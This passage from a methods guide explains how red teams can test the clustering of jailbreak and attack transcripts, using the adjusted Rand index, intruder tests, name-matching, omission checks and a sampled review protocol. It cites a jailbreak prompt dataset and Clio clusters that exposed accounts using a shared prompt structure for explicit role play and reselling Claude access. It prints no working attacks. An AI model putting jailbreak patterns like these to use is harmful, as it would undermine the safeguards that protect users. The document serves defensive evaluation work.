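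| Version | Clusters | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN alone | 359 | 0.122 | 2.322 |
| Tidied with embeddings | 250 | 0.156 | 0.569 |
| Tidied with GPT-4o | 232 | 0.674 | 0.635 |

GPT-4o's version does much better on the silhouette score and slightly worse on the Davies–Bouldin index. Discarding incoherent clusters before scoring probably improved both results.

Islam also asked two people whether the assigned themes fitted 500 random posts from X. GPT-4o's themes fitted 78.4% of the posts, compared with 56.2% for themes assigned by embedding similarity and 38.7% for BERTopic's topics. But GPT-4o condensed the cluster names into 14 broad themes and assigned those directly to the posts, so the check is only weak evidence about the 232 clusters.

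### Copying the size of a taxonomy

A team can compare its clusters with a list of attack categories that doesn't come from the embeddings, but the comparison must be a test that the clusters could fail. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) built a large set of jailbreak prompts and sorted the underlying requests into 14 categories of cyberattack. They then ran k-means on the requests, set to produce 14 clusters. Most categories each fell mainly in one cluster, and the researchers concluded that the clustering validated their categories.

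The matching totals are not evidence, because k-means would have returned 14 clusters for almost any collection. Concentration is better evidence in principle, but the dataset combines 125 requests with 912 attack strategies, so each request appears about 912 times. Password cracking and privilege escalation, two of the paper's three examples of concentrated categories, have exactly 912 records each, so each appears to contain one request repeated 912 times, and k-means puts identical texts in the same cluster. The malware category, with about 65,550 records, is spread over several clusters.

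The categories are also an uncertain standard. Six language models chose them by majority vote, and when two human experts agreed on a category, the vote matched it 71.1% of the time.

A fairer test would remove the copies, try several numbers of clusters, and compare the agreement with what chance would produce.

### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index makes that comparison by looking at pairs of items. Let *p* be the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, *q* the number that the second puts together, *s* the number that both put together, and *N* the number of all possible pairs. Two random groupings with the same group sizes would share *pq*/*N* pairs on average. The index is

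(*s* − *pq*/*N*) / ((*p* + *q*)/2 − *pq*/*N*)

The eight invented transcripts form 28 pairs. Grouping by request puts T1, T2 and T7 together, and T3, T4 and T5 together, which makes six pairs. Grouping by technique keeps T1, T2 and T7 together but pairs T3 with T4 and T5 with T6, which makes five. The groupings share four pairs: the three among T1, T2 and T7, and the pair T3 and T4. Chance would give 6 × 5 / 28, or 1.07, so the index is

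(4 − 1.07) / (5.5 − 1.07) = 0.66

The unadjusted Rand index is the share of pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. Here it is 25/28, or 0.89, largely because both groupings keep most pairs apart. The adjusted index corrects for this. It is 0 when either grouping is compared with a clustering that puts all eight transcripts in one cluster or one that leaves each transcript on its own.

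Large groups dominate the index because the number of pairs grows with the square of a group's size. Suppose people sort 150 transcripts into one group of 100 and ten groups of 5. An algorithm finds the group of 100 but leaves the other 50 transcripts ungrouped. The index is still 0.98, although the algorithm missed ten of the eleven groups. A red team should therefore calculate the index again with the largest groups left out.

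The team also needs to state a rule for noise points. HDBSCAN software usually gives them all the same label, so calculating the index without adjustment treats them as one cluster. The team can instead count each noise point as its own group, or leave the noise points out and report how much of the collection they make up.

### Comparison with groups made by people

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, used the adjusted Rand index to compare several clustering methods with human groupings. They collected 297 faulty language model outputs from 12 tasks, including translation, pizza orders and school mathematics. They explained each fault and grouped the faults within each task by type. GPT-4o then wrote its own explanations, which the clustering methods grouped.

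Some methods used a language model to group the explanations. The model either received them all in one prompt or took them one at a time, adding each to an existing type of fault or starting a new type. The researchers also made synthetic data by having GPT-4o reword a known set of faults many times.

| Method | Real faults | Synthetic faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all at once | 0.17 | 0.83 |
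| GPT-4o, all at once | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one at a time | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one at a time | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, all at once | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Nearly every method did far better on the synthetic faults, where each group consists of rewordings of one description. A red team that tests its clustering only on attacks written by a language model could similarly overestimate how well it works.

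Every method scored low on the real tasks, but these scores are a poor basis for rejecting k-means and HDBSCAN. Both used embeddings from BERT, the 2018 model that *Sentence-BERT* improved on. The researchers tuned the settings on synthetic data, while the real tasks had only 9 to 38 faults each. The minimum cluster sizes they tried for HDBSCAN included 10, 15 and 20, and even a minimum of 10 would label all 9 faults in the smallest task as noise. But k-means had one advantage, because it was given the number of groups that people had made.

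Errors in GPT-4o's explanations also lowered the scores. Only 66.3% of the explanations described the same fault as the human explanation, and no clustering method can recover a fault missing from the text. When GPT-4o grouped the explanations one at a time, the index was 0.41 for pizza orders, where 94.1% of the explanations matched, and 0.00 for questions about lifestyle, where 19.0% did. But accurate explanations were not enough by themselves, since the index was only 0.04 for school mathematics, where 88.2% matched.

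Part of the disagreement is about the level of detail. The people had separate groups for wrong pizza toppings and wrong variables, while GPT-4o merged the two under mislabelled entities, and either choice is defensible. The study lacks a second human grouping of the same faults, which would show how much people disagree among themselves. A score of 0.17 would be respectable if two people scored only 0.25 against each other, but poor if they scored 0.8.

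Scale also limits the advantage of language models. When Chirkova and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the synthetic faults in one prompt, its score fell from 1 with 100 faults to 0.05 with 1,000. The one-at-a-time method held up better, but it needs at least one model call per transcript and a list of types short enough to fit in the prompt.

### Finding the intruder

Sorting a whole sample is slow, but the intruder test requires a much smaller judgement. A reviewer sees several members of one cluster and one text from another, and tries to pick the odd one out. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang et al., 2009) introduced a version for topic models that uses lists of words.

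Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, ran the test on book-review sentences clustered with UMAP and HDBSCAN. GPT-4.1 acted as the reviewer and had to pick out the intruder from a set of five sentences, four of them from the same cluster, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Members shown | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the nearest cluster |
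|---|---|---|
| Closest to the cluster's centre | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Chosen at random | 77.4% | 72.4% |

The choice of members changed the score by 17 to 22 points, while the choice of intruder changed it by at most 5. Central members are the most alike, so testing only those measures the core of the cluster. Reviewers will open other members too, which makes 72.4% the most relevant figure. If GPT-4.1 either recognised the intruder or guessed at random, it recognised the intruder in about 66% of these sets:

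(0.724 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.655

Majer and colleagues read the errors and found two kinds. In some, the cluster was sound and GPT-4.1 chose badly. In others, the cluster mixed opposite opinions about the same subject, and GPT-4.1 picked a genuine member that disagreed with the rest. An attack cluster could fail similarly by mixing different requests that use the same tool. Reading a few dozen errors would show a team whether to fix the clusters or change the judge.

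The test can also be too easy. If all members of a cluster are in Portuguese or come from the hospital scenario, a reviewer can spot an English or banking intruder without noticing the technique. The intruder should therefore match the members in language, scenario and rough length. For clusters found by HDBSCAN, the team also needs to report the share of transcripts left as noise, because the test never samples them.

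### Assigning new transcripts from the names alone

The intruder test does not evaluate the cluster names, which most reviewers will use to navigate the clusters. Miller and Alexander's matching test does, and it is stricter when the transcripts were not used to write the names.

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, tested names this way while comparing the subjects covered by text and speech datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a title, a description and inclusion rules for each of 64 clusters, using texts near the cluster's centre and counterexamples from neighbouring clusters. Given the full list and an unseen text, it then chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

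That is far above chance, but a reviewer who searched by name with the same accuracy would look in the wrong cluster 44% of the time. Confusing forged notices that request a calendar with those that request a password delays the reviewer by a minute, but confusing either with medical attacks could hide a serious case. It helps to also count how often the right cluster is among the top three choices and how often a wrong choice is at least in the right broad category.

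Random guessing is also too low a baseline when clusters differ in size. If one cluster contains a fifth of the transcripts, a reviewer who always chooses it will be right 20% of the time. Testing the same number of transcripts from each cluster avoids this problem.

A model that applies cluster names it wrote itself may do better than a person would, because it interprets a vague phrase the same way when writing the name and when applying it. People should therefore repeat part of the test.

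### Reading the members and the names

The most extensive human review comes from Clio. Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters, or about 32 per cluster. Of these clusters, 100 came from random conversations with Claude and 83 from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flagged.

| Part of Clio | Amount checked | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
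| Accurate summaries | 200 conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Accurate cluster names | 183 clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Accurate names for broader categories | about 183 categories | 95% | 99% |

The 3% of conversations that did not clearly belong in their clusters were often subtly misplaced. For example, a request to analyse a share price was in a cluster about business case studies.

The gap between 99% and 96% is too small to show that flagged clusters get worse names. The difference is one inaccurate name in 100 versus about three in 83, and the 95% confidence interval for the flagged clusters runs from about 90% to 99%.

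It is also easier to reach high accuracy when judging whether a name fits than when choosing between names. The review covered only the conversations inside each cluster, so it could not detect similar ones that Clio had put elsewhere.

When two people review the same names, their raw agreement can look impressive simply because most names pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

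If two reviewers each accept 95% of the names, they would agree by chance 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47. Islam's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.82, which is high.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on conversations whose topics they knew. They chose broad topics by hand, had a language model write narrower topics and conversations within each, and spread the conversations evenly over 15 languages. Clio clustered the conversations without seeing the topics, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting topic from the known list. Of the 19,476 ordinary conversations on 20 topics, 94% ended up under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

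Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's evasiveness about harm, lower-quality synthetic conversations, and overlap between topics such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

The 84% is the more relevant figure for red teams, but it probably overstates how well Clio would sort their transcripts. Clio received the correct list of topics for the final step, so the test measured whether its clusters mixed topics, not whether it would have discovered the topics itself. Very small clusters also make a high score easier, since a cluster of one conversation cannot mix topics. The topics also correspond to requests, so the test provides no evidence about grouping by technique.

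### Looking for missed members

A cluster may contain only forged notices and still miss half of the forged notices in the collection. A reviewer relying on it would underestimate how common the technique is, and the success rate calculated from the cluster could also be wrong.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, checked for such omissions after sorting 70 million claims made by language models into groups meant to share the same meaning. They had a language model judge 15,000 small samples from the groups. It rated the groups' quality at 4.17 out of 5 on average, and judged that 13.79% of the similar claims it checked outside each group should have been inside.

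The judge's own errors could account for much of that 13.79%. Its decisions about omissions had an F1 of 83.5 out of 100 against human labels, and the two people who provided those labels agreed on 87% of 360 examples. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of real omissions and wrongly reports an omission in 10% of the other cases. A team can then estimate the true rate as

(reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false-alarm rate)

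With these invented error rates, the result is (0.138 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 5%. A small change in the false-alarm rate would change this result a lot, so the team needs to measure that rate on its own transcripts.

People found overall quality harder to judge than omissions. The two annotators' quality ratings correlated at only 0.44, and the judge's ratings correlated at 0.68 with the final human labels. "Does this transcript belong in this cluster?" is therefore a better question for a red team than "How good is this cluster?"

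The omission rate also depends on which outsiders the judge examines. The nearest outsiders will include more omissions than a random selection would, so 13.79% is not the share of all matching claims that the groups missed. If the team finds candidates with the same encoder it used for clustering, it may never find a translated attack that the encoder places far away. Some candidates should come from another source, such as transcripts with the same tool call or technique tag.

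### Random groups and repeated runs

A generic name fits almost any set of attacks, so reviewers might accept one even for 50 transcripts picked at random. The control is to make random groups of the same sizes as the real clusters, name them with the same model and prompt, and mix the two sets before people review them. If 96% of the names for the real clusters pass but 90% of the names for the random groups do too, the 96% is weak evidence that the clusters are meaningful. It is much stronger evidence if only 20% of the random groups' names pass. Miller and Alexander used a comparison with random groups for a similar purpose when choosing the number of clusters.

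A harder version of the test checks the boundaries between clusters. The team pools two neighbouring clusters, splits the transcripts into two groups at random, and has the model explain the difference. If reviewers find this split as convincing as the algorithm's, the boundary is arbitrary, though the pooled cluster may still be useful.

The adjusted Rand index between repeated runs measures how stable the clustering is as a whole, but a reviewer also needs to know which clusters are stable. For each cluster, the team can find the cluster in the second run that shares the most transcripts with it, then divide the number of shared transcripts by the number of distinct transcripts in the two clusters. If 35 of a cluster's 40 transcripts are in its best match, which also contains 5 others, the overlap is 35/45, or 0.78. Clusters with an overlap below about a half should not appear in a report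 as findings.

A perfectly stable method can still do badly. Chirkova and colleagues also tested agglomerative clustering, the family of methods that includes average linkage. It has no random element, so its score was the same in all three runs, but that score was only 0.05.

Changing the encoder is a stricter test than changing the random start, because groups that appear with different encoders are less likely to result from how one model was trained. But the two general encoders that Song and colleagues tested both mainly capture the request, so they could produce very similar clusters that are useless to a team looking for techniques. It would be more informative to cluster the technique descriptions and the full attack texts separately and compare the results.

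### Whether clusters change what reviewers do

The best evidence that clusters change decisions comes from Anthropic's safety work. One large Clio cluster contained many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role play, and staff removed the accounts after investigating. Another cluster led them to people reselling access to Claude. According to Tamkin and colleagues, simple text matching would have missed the formats used in several of the abuse attempts.

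Clusters also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A reviewer reading these conversations one at a time might have dismissed each as an isolated error.

These cases show that reviewers can act on clusters, but Tamkin and colleagues did not measure the time saved or compare the results with those of staff working without Clio. A keyword search or a list sorted by severity might have led to some of the same accounts. The cases also come from ordinary chatbot use, where abuse is rare, while nearly everything in a red-teaming collection is an attack.

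A red team could run its own small trial. It would divide the collection into two halves of similar difficulty, and each reviewer would spend an hour on each half, using clusters for one and a list sorted by severity for the other. Half of the reviewers would use the clusters first, and the team would also vary which half of the collection goes with which method. The main result would be the number of distinct problems each reviewer finds with each method.

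For a trial in which each person tries both methods, the approximate number of reviewers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level is

*n* = 7.84 × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference across reviewers. If a team wants to detect a difference of three extra problems per hour and the standard deviation is four, it needs about 14 reviewers, or 16 to allow for the small sample. Few red teams have that many to spare, so several teams may need to pool their results.

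The trial should also record which problems reviewers would fix first. Clusters could help reviewers find more problems but also draw their attention to the largest groups and away from cases like T8.

### A test protocol with sample sizes

The following plan suits a collection of about 20,000 representatives in 200 clusters. The hours are based on assumed times of three minutes to check a summary against its transcript, two minutes to read a transcript and 20 seconds to read a summary. The last column gives the approximate 95% confidence interval for a plausible result.

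| Check | Sample | Hours of human work | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 summaries checked against their transcripts | 10 | A result of 96% means 92–98% |
| Members and names | 50 clusters and 50 random groups, with 20 summaries from each | 11 | 3% misplaced in the real clusters means 2–4% |
| Intruders | 200 sets of four random members and one intruder from the nearest cluster | 5 | 75% means 69–81% |
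| Names alone | 500 unseen transcripts assigned by a model, 100 of them also by a person | 3 | 56% for the model means 52–60% |
| Missed members | 300 outsiders, ten for each of 30 clusters | 2.5 | 14% means 10–18% |
| Human grouping | 150 transcripts from ten neighbouring clusters, sorted separately by two people | 10 | Found by resampling |
| Stability | Five random starts, five runs with a tenth of the transcripts left out, and two other encoders | Computing only | Reported for each cluster |

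The total is about 42 hours, or roughly one working week. The summaries come first because errors in them affect every later check. The team should set aside the 500 unseen transcripts before clustering, then assign each one to a finished cluster, for example the one with the nearest centre. Without these assignments, there is no recorded answer to compare with the chosen name.

The intervals for members and for missed members assume independent judgements, but errors tend to be concentrated in a few bad clusters. Resampling whole clusters gives a more accurate interval. A sample of 50 clusters can also easily miss the ones with the most serious attacks. Someone should therefore separately check every cluster that contains a transcript with the highest severity score.

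The transcripts for the human grouping come from neighbouring clusters, because 150 transcripts drawn at random from 200 clusters would contain very few pairs that belong together. The two people should group them without seeing the clusters or each other's groups. The adjusted Rand index between their two groupings is then a realistic target for the algorithm.

The team should write down what score it will accept before seeing any results, since almost any score can be made to sound good afterwards. The right standard depends on how the clusters will be used. If they are only a rough guide to what to read, it is acceptable for their names to lead people to the wrong cluster a third of the time. That error rate is too high for a published count of attacks by technique, which needs fixed labels checked by hand.

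How a clustering fails suggests what to change. If people disagree with each other as much as with the algorithm, the team should first write a clearer definition of a group. If people agree with each other but the clusters follow language or subject matter, a different facet will probably help more than a different algorithm. If people do well on the intruder test but can't use the cluster names to sort transcripts, the clusters may be fine and only the names need rewriting.
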